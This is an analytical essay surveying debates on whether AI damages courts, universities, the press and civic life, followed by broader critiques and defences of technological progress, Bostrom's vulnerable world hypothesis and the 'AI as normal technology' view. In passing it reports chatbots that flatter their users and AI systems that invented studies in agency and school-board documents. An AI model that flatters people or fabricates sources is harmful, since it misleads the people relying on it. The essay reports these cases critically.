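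In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, an interview with the two, Hendrix (2026) summarises their view: AI usually does this damage while working exactly as intended. They therefore do not mainly blame misuse. They argue from the design of AI systems, sociological theory and examples. They cite other people's studies but do not measure any effect themselves, or estimate how much worse any court, university or newspaper has become since it began to use AI.

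### What institutions need

Hartzog and Silbey argue that an institution lasts only as long as people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence. Hierarchy helps sustain that belief. When each role has its own powers and duties, people know who made a decision and who can overrule it, as when a defendant appeals to a higher court. Explaining decisions also helps, because someone who knows why a decision went against them can accept or dispute it.

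Institutions also have to adapt. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to preventing birth defects after the polio vaccine succeeded. Adapting often requires somebody to object to the way things are done, sometimes at personal risk. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. In 1983 a system error produced a warning of an American missile attack, and Petrov disobeyed orders by not passing it on.

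Finally, expertise takes years to pass on. Much of a hospital's expertise is in habits that doctors learn from more experienced colleagues, and people who take over a job learn things from their predecessors that no manual contains.

### Affordances

An affordance is something that an object's design makes easy or hard to do. A coffee mug, for example, is easy to lift to the mouth. Hartzog and Silbey think AI makes it easy to hand over a task, defer to the answer and do without other people. They therefore reject the view that AI is a neutral tool whose effects depend on its user.

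Hartzog and Silbey consider a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson for using AI legitimately in public administration. Humans would stay clearly accountable, staff would be able to check that the software worked, and agencies would avoid AI wherever it undermined their legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that such safeguards rarely survive pressure to save money or finish quickly.

Much of the argument depends on this reply, which is a prediction about how people will behave. The design of AI cannot establish that prediction by itself, because rules, training or professional pride may stop people from taking a tempting shortcut. One of Hartzog and Silbey's own footnotes describes an institution that resisted. When commercial legal databases offered universities discounts on condition that law schools trained students on their products, legal academics built free public databases instead.

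### The three charges

Hartzog and Silbey first argue that AI erodes expertise whether it is right or wrong. When it is right, staff practise less and newcomers lose their training, as in the Junior Loop. Somebody also has to find and repair its mistakes. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration, for example, reported that the agency's AI system, Elsa, invented studies.

An institution can spend time fixing AI's mistakes and still save time overall. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand and 20 minutes to produce with AI and check, but one AI report in ten then needs another hour of rewriting. The average AI report takes 26 minutes, less than half the time needed to write one by hand. Lost skill is the more serious worry, because it may go unnoticed until experienced staff retire.

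Hartzog and Silbey also say that AI can only look backwards, because it learns from existing data, and so rarely produces original ideas. This is out of date, since AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. But many questions still need new experiments or observations, however capable the system.

The second charge is that AI bypasses the people who would otherwise make and question decisions. If software decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, a patient may learn that a treatment will cost more but not why. Somebody still chose the rule, but that choice is harder to see, and it was made by people who write software instead of people who know about health care. The insurer may also have removed the employee who would have noticed absurd results. Software has no job to lose and no reason to challenge an instruction, so Hartzog and Silbey doubt that it would do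 what Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when he judged a Soviet missile warning to be a false alarm.

The third charge is that AI isolates people. Time with a chatbot replaces time with other people, and a chatbot that flatters its users gives them little practice in handling disagreement. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that creates more work for whoever receives it. Among recipients, 54% saw the sender as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy. These are reported opinions about bad work, and careless work done without AI might have annoyed colleagues just as much.

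### Courts

The argument about decisions is strongest in law. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a tax authority that demands $100,000 from someone because its AI system has found unpaid tax. The authority cannot explain the calculation but assumes it is accurate and unbiased. They also imagine a judge who passes an unusually long sentence because software has calculated the best balance between deterrence, rehabilitation and punishment. Neither the taxpayer nor the defendant can contest the reasoning or tell whether the state would treat a similar person in the same way. Some grounds for leniency, such as whether a defendant takes responsibility, also require a judgement about that person's story, which a statistical average cannot supply.

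A language model could give written reasons for each decision, but those reasons, like some judges', might not describe how it reached the result. A higher court can hold a judge to the stated reasons, but it could do the same with AI only if a human official adopted the reasons and took responsibility for them. A law requiring officials to do this would answer much of the objection.

Judges who rely on a recommended sentence could lose expertise because they get less practice at weighing cases. Hartzog and Silbey say little about isolation in their account of law, though a defendant might well feel that nobody had listened.

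### Universities

The main danger in universities is to expertise. Students who hand the difficult part of an assignment to AI don't learn what it was meant to teach. Researchers who rely on AI may drift towards questions with numerical answers and neglect those that need interpretation. Hartzog and Silbey also expect AI to pull written work towards the average and away from the unusual ideas that lead to breakthroughs.

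Academic decisions depend, through peer review and tenure, on a hierarchy of people who have shown they can tell good work from bad. If software does the judging, a rejected researcher has no expert to argue with. In a survey of American schools by the Center for Democracy and Technology, half the students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. Hartzog and Silbey fear that students who lose faith in their teachers will stop believing that a degree is worth the fees.

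*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) warns that institutions may mistake a finished product for evidence that a person has exercised judgement. It accepts that AI can help people learn, by producing counterarguments or letting them practise outside class, and it does not ask everyone to be able to work unaided. This narrower criticism seems more useful than a general objection to AI, because a university can respond by changing how it examines students.

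### The press

AI harms journalism partly from outside the newsroom. Cheap generated articles and videos compete with reporting for readers' attention, and refuting a falsehood takes far more effort than producing one. A newspaper that banned its staff from using AI would still face this competition. Hartzog and Silbey admit that the internet had already caused a similar glut of content, but think AI has made it much worse.

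Proponents of this argument worry that AI in newsrooms will replace journalists' judgement about what to ask and their courage to question powerful people. Editors who publish whatever the software rates as plausible lose a chance for somebody to object. Readers used to agreeable, personalised answers may also lose patience with reporters who tell them unwelcome things. This claim about readers is speculative, and partisan newspapers were flattering their readers long before chatbots existed.

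### Civic life

On civic life, Hartzog and Silbey rely on the political scientist Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone*, which describes how Americans withdrew from clubs, committees and neighbourhood groups after the 1960s. Putnam thinks a society works better when people help one another without expecting an immediate return, trusting that somebody else will help them later. Such trust grows out of repeated contact, which people have less of when they get company from a chatbot and send an AI agent to do the shopping.

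The other two charges apply to local government. School boards have begun to draft policies with AI, and one in Alaska produced a mobile phone policy that cited nonexistent studies. A city might use a chatbot to hear residents' complaints, and then no official would learn from them. AI can help a resident write a complaint, but getting something done about it usually takes a coalition of people who trust one another.

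Whether AI reduces human contact depends on what people would otherwise do with the time they spend using it. An evening with a chatbot might replace one with friends or one in front of the television. AI could also bring people together. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a handbook, includes chapters on how language models might support public deliberation and calls AI's effect on democracy "not predetermined".

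### Perlman's question: compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to the paper in January 2026, and Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints the summary of his reply. Perlman argues that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with, but seem to be comparing it with ideal institutions. Real courts are often slow and expensive, and universities and newspapers also fall short of their ideals. Asterisk's *Saving Academics from Themselves* takes a similar view of academic research, where peer review was already struggling with the number of submissions.

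Perlman's best example is a person who cannot afford a lawyer, for whom the alternative to flawed help from AI is usually no help. Suppose 100 tenants face eviction and all have a valid defence. In this invented example, about 80 would use it successfully with a lawyer, 50 with a chatbot and 20 alone. Chatbots would then lead to about 30 fewer successful defences than lawyers, but 30 more than no help.

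| | 10 tenants have lawyers | 60 tenants have lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 26 succeed | 56 succeed |
| Only tenants without lawyers use the chatbot | 53 succeed | 68 succeed |
| Every tenant uses the chatbot instead of a lawyer | 50 succeed | 50 succeed |

The chatbot helps in places where few tenants have lawyers, even if it drives every lawyer out of business, but where most tenants have lawyers, it helps only if those tenants keep them. A chatbot that left tenants with only a 10% chance, perhaps because it invented legal precedents, would be worse than nothing in either place.

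Hartzog and Silbey could answer that they are concerned about the court as well as the tenant. If AI makes it easy to file a case, judges may have less time for each one. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) found that people without lawyers brought 16.8% of non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts in 2025, up from a long-run average of 11%. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the data cannot prove AI caused the rise. Filing a case is also different from winning it, and *The New Pro Se* (2026) traces this distinction through earlier research on access to justice. Artigliere, Horrigan and Jones take a middle position in *Force Multiplier?*, calling generative AI a stress test for legal institutions, with real opportunities as well as structural risks.

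Perlman's objection shows that Hartzog and Silbey have not established a net loss, but it does not establish a net gain. Perlman disclosed that the AI model Claude helped draft the reply, which has no bearing on whether the objection is sound.

### Horwitz on precaution and earlier decline

The legal scholar Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He thinks the papers disagree partly about how to decide under uncertainty. Perlman wants ordinary cost-benefit analysis, weighing the likely gains and losses of each use of AI. Hartzog and Silbey can be read as taking a precautionary approach, in which a catastrophic and irreversible threat justifies strong action before anyone can estimate its probability.

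The precautionary reading makes their lack of measurements easier to defend, but it requires some reason to think the damage would be irreversible. Lost expertise is the strongest example, because a profession that stops training newcomers may have nobody left to teach them. But a university that regrets relying on AI for its exams can go back to examining students in person. Precaution also has drawbacks, some of which would fall on the tenants without lawyers.

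Hartzog and Silbey's remedies are also milder than their diagnosis. They recommend tackling inequality, reforming elections, acting locally and banning some practices outright, such as facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data. Neither ban would stop courts or universities from using chatbots. Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog discussed this tension in *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (2026), along with the case for building tools for particular institutions instead of deploying general-purpose ones. If such tools would be safer, the problem lies more in current products than in AI itself. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus praises Hartzog and Silbey's paper but also thinks its argument applies only to current approaches.

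Horwitz also argues that trust in institutions and respect for hierarchy were declining before AI. In 2020, reporters at the New York Times protested against the opinion editor, James Bennet, although the news and opinion departments were separate. The publisher gave way and Bennet lost his job. On this view, AI is "an accelerant" of a decline already under way. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) likewise holds that institutional life had weakened before AI, and that models trained on web text reflect this. It reports that one model's internal representations leaned towards individualism and away from roles and responsibilities, which is evidence about the model rather than any institution.

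If Horwitz is right, a fall in trust since chatbots arrived is not enough to show that AI caused it. Suppose trust in the press fell by one percentage point a year both before and after 2022. AI would then have had no visible effect, even though trust would be lower than ever.

### What would test the charges

Each charge contains a claim that researchers could test.

| Charge | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
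|---|---|---|
| AI erodes expertise | Years later, people who trained with AI do worse without it than similar people who trained unaided | They do as well or better at the skills their work still requires |
| AI short-circuits decisions | Officials who use AI miss more planted errors, and people find it harder to get a reason or a correction | Officials catch as many errors, and people get reasons and corrections at least as often |
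| AI isolates people | People who receive AI tools at random spend less time with others and cooperate less | The tools replace solitary activities, and cooperation stays the same |

The results may depend on how people use AI. According to Thomson Reuters' *GenAI governance gap*, a University of Minnesota study of legal tasks found that using AI to synthesise material improved participants' later reasoning without it, while using it for revision made the strongest participants' work worse.

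Part of the objection to AI making decisions is moral, so no experiment could refute it. Someone may hold that the state must never imprison a person unless a human gives the reasons, even if software would choose fairer sentences. Researchers could test whether the public would accept sentences chosen by software, but public acceptance would not make them legitimate to someone who holds this view.

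The claim that AI will destroy institutions is harder to test than any of the three charges, because Hartzog and Silbey set no date and don't say how much damage counts as destruction. A fair test would look for institutions that had stopped doing their jobs, such as universities whose degrees employers ignored or courts that people with good cases no longer used. It would then compare places that adopted AI early with similar places that adopted it late, allowing for the decline already under way in both. This comparison would be difficult for the press, because AI-generated articles also reach the readers of newspapers that refuse to use AI.

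## The case for rethinking technological progress

Hartzog and Silbey blame the design of AI for the damage they expect. Other writers blame a much older mistake about technology in general, and see AI as its latest product. They dispute the progress narrative, the belief that new technology, markets and science improve human life overall. Some think people count an invention's benefits and overlook its harms, while others are more concerned with who decides what engineers build. The philosophers Hans Jonas and Jean-Pierre Dupuy argue that people with so much power have a duty to imagine the worst. Nick Bostrom argues that a civilisation that keeps inventing may eventually invent something that destroys it.

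### Counting the side effects

The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024), an essay on technology's hidden harms, calls the usual idea of progress immature. It opens with the example of leaded petrol. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Car exhaust then spread lead through the air, harming children's brains. The last country to ban leaded petrol did so only in 2021. The essay cites an estimate that lead exposure caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019.

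The essay argues that companies and governments judge an invention by a few figures, such as sales, crop yields or GDP. Those figures leave out externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people, animals or places outside the transaction. Harmful externalities tend to appear later and further away than the benefits, so people seldom trace them to their source. A firm that spends money to prevent them is also at a disadvantage against firms that don't. The essay concludes that harm is a normal result of how people develop technology, and that it will grow as technology becomes more powerful.

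The conclusion depends on how typical the examples are. The Consilience Project lists asbestos, thalidomide and the pesticide DDT, and argues that they differ from other inventions mainly in how visible their harms are. But it chose these examples because they caused harm, so they cannot show how common such harm is among inventions.

Its main case study, the Haber-Bosch process, is a better test because the benefits were so large. The process, which reached industrial scale in 1913, turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia for fertiliser. The essay estimates that almost two-fifths of the people now alive would not exist without it. The essay weighs this benefit against more than thirty harms. Fertiliser runs off fields into rivers and feeds algae, which leave dead zones where sea life cannot breathe. High-yield grains displaced thousands of older crop varieties. Some of the harms are only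 distantly connected to the invention, such as the clearing of the Amazon for cattle, which the essay includes because a smaller population would want less beef.

A list of side effects, however long, does not show net harm. The Consilience Project does not estimate the size of most of the effects it lists, and it admits that they overlap and that some of the causal links are stronger than others. It also traces the harms much further than the benefits. If fertiliser is partly responsible for deforestation because it allowed billions more people to live, it is also partly responsible for whatever those people have enjoyed and achieved. The Project does not call Haber-Bosch a mistake, and says that freeing people from famine was good. It is surely right that nobody can judge an invention without counting the harms, but this falls far short of showing that humanity is heading for a "civilizational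 cliff edge".

### The record of gains

Defenders of progress usually point to longer lives and falling poverty. The Consilience Project thinks they have picked convenient figures, but some of its own figures are no better chosen. It says that roughly as many people live in extreme poverty today as in 1800. Since the world's population has grown from about one billion to more than eight billion, that would mean the share in extreme poverty has fallen by about seven-eighths. The project also reports almost no reduction over thirty years in poverty measured at $6.85 a day. That is true of the number of people below the line, but their share of the world's population fell from about two-thirds in 1990 to under half.

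The essay points out that much of the rise in life expectancy comes from fewer deaths in infancy, but this hardly counts against progress. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before the age of five, compared with fewer than one in twenty today. The essay's doubts about the quality of the extra years are better founded, since average lifespan does not measure chronic illness, loneliness or the rise in suicide among American teenagers. Even so, Bostrom calls the cumulative effect of invention so far "overwhelmingly positive" in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), although his paper is about how invention could end in disaster.

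Past gains do not guarantee future ones. The Consilience Project's best argument is that side effects now reach the whole world before anyone understands them. Much depends on whether societies are also getting faster at correcting their mistakes. Midgley also helped develop the chlorofluorocarbons that later damaged the ozone layer. Chemists raised the alarm in 1974, governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Leaded gasoline took a century to eliminate. Two cases cannot establish a trend, but they show that the speed of correction varies a great deal.

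The Consilience Project says that for a change to count as progress, "it must systematically identify and internalize its externalities". Under this standard, designers would first ask whether they could remove the cause of a problem or adapt an existing tool. If they still needed something new, a "yellow team" would search for harm it might do elsewhere, much as a red team searches for ways to make a product fail. Designers would favour solutions that meet several needs at once, such as farming that restores the soil. The essay counts AI among the technologies that could cause a global catastrophe, and regulators would demand proof that these were safe before anyone deployed them.

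The voluntary parts of this programme conflict with the essay's account of competition. If careful firms lose to careless ones, good design habits will not spread without laws to enforce them. Yet the essay also describes how companies use lobbying and campaign donations to shape laws in their favour. It calls for limits on both but does not explain who would have the power to impose them.

### A progress advocate's answer

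Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute to promote a new philosophy of progress, accepts some of this criticism. His essay *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve* calls progress "messy" and says its benefits "come with inextricable costs and risks", including pollution, carcinogens and "rogue AI". He advocates "solutionism", which means admitting that the problems are real and setting out to solve them. The essay is a chapter of his book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, which defends technology as good because it promotes human well-being, not for its own sake. An earlier essay, *Draft for comment*, called safety "a part of progress, not something opposed to it".

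Crawford and the Consilience Project therefore both observe that solutions create new problems. The Consilience Project considers this a trap, while Crawford thinks it is how progress works. They disagree about whether the new problems are usually smaller than the old ones. Leaded petrol was a terrible trade because it made engines run better but damaged children's brains. Antibiotics have bred resistant bacteria, but few people would give up antibiotics to avoid that. Neither side has examined enough cases to show which kind is more common.

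Caution can also cause deaths. American regulators spared many children severe deformities by withholding approval of thalidomide. But if the same caution delays a vaccine that would save 10,000 lives a year, 10,000 people die for each year of delay. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people the vaccine would have saved. Requiring proof of safety therefore makes most sense where the possible harm is enormous or irreversible, and much less sense as a rule for every invention.

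### Who directs technology

The American historian Lewis Mumford, who died in 1990, was more interested in why people assume technology will do more good than harm than in tallying its costs. He called this assumption the myth of the machine. Conor McGlynn, in the magazine Compact, compares the myth to theodicy, the branch of theology that explains how a good God can permit evil. People who believe the myth credit technology for its benefits and blame its harms on those who misused it. McGlynn sees the same habit in debates about AI. For instance, when students who rely on chatbots learn less, commentators blame schools for failing to adapt.

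Mumford traced the myth back well before the Industrial Revolution. He used the word "megamachine" for the organised workforces that built Egypt's pyramids, in which people were the moving parts. The pyramids were a feat of organisation that mainly served the pharaohs, which shows that technical achievement need not bring human benefit. Mumford's remedy was a change of belief. He wrote that the gates of the "technocratic prison" would open as soon as people chose to walk out. Pollock, Bell and Barbier, in *In Tech We Trust*, similarly hope that a sense of mutual dependence will lead societies to restrain themselves. The Consilience Project gives a good reason to doubt that this would be enough. Technology brings power in markets and wars, so a group that gives it up is likely to lose to groups that keep it.

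*Forces of Production* (1984), David Noble's history of automated machine tools in post-war America, gives a more concrete account of how power shapes machines. Engineers could record a skilled machinist's movements and play them back, which left the machinist in charge of the program. Alternatively, programmers in an office could write the instructions, an approach called numerical control. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because it took power away from the shop floor. If he was right, efficiency alone did not decide which technology won. But there was also a technical reason to choose numerical control, because the US Air Force, which paid for much of the research, needed aircraft parts too complex for a machinist to record by hand.

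Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, applied Noble's argument to AI in a talk on 23 November 2026, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026). She quotes his argument that researchers need funding and so anticipate what governments and owners want, rather than independently serving "some disembodied progress". Watters objects both to predictions of doom and to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's description of AI as a normal technology, because she thinks both make AI's spread seem inevitable. She wants people to see that they can refuse it. She also says that AI still does not work as advertised, which is hard to reconcile with how much software it now writes. Her argument about power does not depend on this claim, since a technology can work very well and still mostly benefit its owners.

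In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson dispute the "productivity bandwagon", the idea that wages rise automatically as workers become more productive. Suppose ten people pack 1,000 boxes a day, and their employer installs a machine that packs 1,900 with two attendants. Output per worker rises from 100 boxes to 950, but a third attendant would add nothing, so the employer has no reason to hire one or to pay more. If the employer instead buys a tool that lets each person pack 150 boxes, an extra worker is worth more than before, and employers have reason to compete for staff.

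Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that the direction of innovation matters as well as its speed, and that societies can choose that direction. In their account, British workers gained little from the first decades of industrialisation. Wages rose strongly only later, when new industries created new kinds of work, and workers won the vote and formed unions. Their proposals include taxing labour and capital more equally, so that employers have less reason to automate jobs just to save tax.

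Acemoglu and Johnson agree that industrial technology made workers' descendants far richer, but they think this took political struggle and was not guaranteed. It is hard to know what would have happened without the struggle, and historians still dispute how slowly early wages grew. Steering innovation is also difficult because nobody can reliably predict which inventions will create jobs. But Acemoglu and Johnson's account fits well with Kulveit and colleagues' worry about AI, since workers won their concessions while employers still needed them.

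### Jonas and the duty to fear

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that modern technology had made older ethics inadequate. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), he pointed out that moral rules had mostly dealt with people who lived near one another and with consequences that soon became visible. People can now alter the climate, or human biology, for generations who have no say. Their power to act also exceeds their ability to predict the results. Jonas concluded that people have a new duty to act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the survival of genuine human life.

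Jonas recommended what he called a heuristics of fear. He argued that people often discover what they value by imagining its loss, so they should deliberately picture the worst that a technology might do and let the picture affect them. When experts disagree, people should give more weight to the gloomy forecast than to the hopeful one. He defended this unequal treatment by arguing that a person may gamble with their own life, but nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity, whatever the odds.

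Most of the argument rests on this ban on gambling, which works only if there is a safe option, and often there isn't one. A world that gave up research on viruses for fear of engineered plagues would be more exposed to natural ones. If every choice carries some chance of catastrophe, the rule forbids them all, and people have to compare probabilities anyway. Jonas partly anticipated this. He allowed that a leader might risk everything to avert a supreme evil, as in a war of survival, but never merely to make life better. That distinction helps with a technology that offers only comfort, but it gives little guidance about one that could both prevent disasters and cause them.

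### Dupuy and the warning that defeats itself

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy took up Jonas's project and defended catastrophism by name. The subtitle of his 2002 book *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* translates as "when the impossible is certain", and English versions of his work call the position enlightened doomsaying. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy writes that humanity's restless ambition gives the modern world its energy and also endangers its future. He thinks the usual answer, the precautionary principle, misses the difficulty. According to Benjamin Delannoy's review of the 2002 book, Dupuy finds the principle limited and perhaps even "self-contradictory". Precaution responds to a lack of knowledge, but Dupuy thinks people often know that a disaster is coming and do not believe it, because they expect a different future as long as the disaster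 is only one possibility.

Announcing the disaster as a certainty leads to a paradox, which Dupuy illustrates with the biblical story of Jonah. God orders Jonah to prophesy the destruction of Nineveh, but Jonah runs away because he foresees that the people will repent, God will spare them, and his prophecy will turn out false. Any prediction of an avoidable catastrophe seems to have the same problem, because it is useful only if people act on it and prevent the catastrophe, which makes the prediction wrong.

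Dupuy rejects the simple solution of making the warning conditional. "If you carry on like this, the city will fall" remains true when people change their ways, but he objects that it restores the comforting second future. He suggests instead that people think in what he calls projected time, where they treat the catastrophe as fixed, imagine themselves living after it, and look back to ask what could have prevented it.

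If the catastrophe is fixed, there would seem to be nothing to prevent, so Dupuy needs a further step. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he distinguishes uncertainty, a limit on what people know, from indeterminacy, a property of the world itself. He thinks the catastrophe stays in the future as something an accident could always bring about. His model is nuclear deterrence during the Cold War, when the prospect of annihilation restrained both sides because neither could rule it out. In *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, a 2025 review of the English translation of the 2002 book, Childs describes this rethinking of time as an attempt to make doomsaying possible again.

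The answer is ingenious but may be unnecessary, because conditional warnings already escape the paradox. The case for projected time therefore depends on the psychological claim that people respond better to a fate than to a risk. This is an empirical question, and believing in fate could just as easily make people give up.

The paradox also leaves a practical problem, because a heeded warning and a false alarm look the same when nothing terrible happens. Jonas thought it would be unjust to mock alarmists afterwards, since being proved wrong might be their achievement. That is fair to alarmists who were right about the danger, but it would also protect those who were not. One way to tell them apart is to look at what happened to people who ignored the warning. Before the year 2000, experts feared that computers would mistake the new year for 1900. Engineers repaired a great deal of software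 and little went wrong, but countries that had done much less work also had few problems, which suggests that some of the alarm was excessive.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck. Building an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but physicists did not know this in advance. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, anyone with a grudge could have destroyed a city, and no government could have confiscated all the glass.

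Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless society leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, there is no reliable way to make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy everything if they could. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

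Such a technology might cause a catastrophe even without appealing to murderers, by rewarding whichever country attacks first, or by giving millions of people a small profit from something that ruins the planet when enough of them do it. It might also go wrong by accident. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Scientists had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If they had been wrong about that, the result could have been catastrophic.

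The risk of continuing to draw from the urn depends on how the odds change with each invention. Suppose each major invention has a one in a thousand chance of being a black ball. After 1,000 inventions, the chance of having drawn at least one is about 63%, and it keeps rising towards certainty. If the chance instead shrinks by a tenth with each invention, perhaps because people get better at spotting danger, the total risk never exceeds 1%. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That seems fair, because survivors would find no black balls in their past whether the urn was safe or they had been lucky.

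### What protection would cost

Bostrom does not recommend that people stop inventing. He argues that a complete halt would be nearly impossible and would itself amount to an existential catastrophe. Improving human nature would not help much. If one person in a million wanted to destroy civilisation, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because very few people would be needed to destroy civilisation with a sufficiently powerful weapon.

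General protection would therefore require states to catch nearly everyone who prepared an attack. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. Surveillance within countries would not stop countries from attacking one another, so the world would also need a global authority strong enough to prevent that.

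*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay, reads Bostrom as advocating this surveillance, but he says only that such a system would be necessary against some inventions and gives no overall verdict on whether to build it. He acknowledges that it could protect dictators from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual, and that a bad world government might never fall. The surveillance system would also give rulers the automated control that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

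The remedy could easily be worse than the danger. Suppose surveillance cut the chance of devastation from 10% to 1% but brought a 15% chance of permanent tyranny. Anyone who thought the two outcomes equally bad should refuse it, but should accept it if the chance of tyranny were only 2%. Nobody knows the real figures, which is a strong reason to look for less drastic protection first.

### Steering without stopping

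People can worry about dangerous inventions without opposing technology. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, a conversation with Crawford, Clara Collier observes that effective altruists, many of whom worry about existential risk, and advocates of progress are both very interested in how to steer that progress. Bostrom proposes differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if every possible technology will eventually be developed, the order matters, such as whether a vaccine arrives before the virus. Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because it could make bombs easier to build, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

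Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar proposal in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for defensive and "acc" for acceleration. Buterin wants faster work on technologies that help people protect themselves, such as clean indoor air, vaccines and secure software. He also wants these technologies to work without a powerful central authority, because he fears concentrated power as well as disaster. Air filters, for instance, protect a building against both natural and engineered viruses without anyone watching the people inside.

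Both proposals keep most of the benefits of invention and avoid the worst features of the panopticon. But they require someone to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, and many are both. Researchers who learn how a virus spreads can use the knowledge to design a vaccine or a weapon. Bostrom accepts that differential development mostly delays the danger, and is no lasting solution where attack remains much easier than defence. In January 2025 Buterin suggested a further safeguard for AI, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. That would be far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera, but it would still need nearly every country with large data centres to cooperate.

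## The argument that AI is a normal technology

Bostrom and Buterin focus mostly on which technologies people invent and in what order. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an invention does little good or harm until people put it to use, which usually takes decades. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that the history of earlier technologies is a good guide to its effects. The term does not imply that those effects will be minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

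If Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are right in "AI as Normal Technology", societies will have time to adapt, and drastic measures against superintelligent AI would do more harm than good. They describe this as the median outcome they expect and do not put a probability on it.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor build on diffusion theory, which describes how a technology spreads into everyday use. They divide the path from a new method to a changed society into four stages. Paul Ohm's June 2026 review of their work in Jotwell illustrates these stages with legal research, and the table extends his example.

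| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A better language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular methods |
| Product | A legal research tool built on the model | Trials of whether the tool helps its users | The model is capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | Lawyers learn to use the tool | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes are costly |
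| Adaptation | Law firms change their staffing and prices, and courts change their rules | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam but that answering exam questions is not what lawyers do at work. Products also have to be reliable. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

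Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. They also examined about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

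The risk of harm also limits how fast AI can learn. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took two decades because developers could not safely put thousands of unsafe cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn by experimenting on people or organisations, as in drug testing.

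Speeding up one step of a process saves little time if the other steps stay slow. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight to test and approve. If AI makes the design a hundred times faster, the process still takes just over eight years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI usually speeds up work that was not causing the delay, because earlier software had already captured much of the available gain.

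### The electric factory

Their model case is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little. Engineers later gave each machine its own motor, as the blog essay *AI's three stage revolution* describes. Owners could then arrange their machines in the order that materials moved through the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures.

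Steam was also slow to bring gains. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that they came only after 1830, partly because few industries used steam at first. If a new machine doubles output in industries that make up 3% of the economy, the whole economy grows by only 3%.

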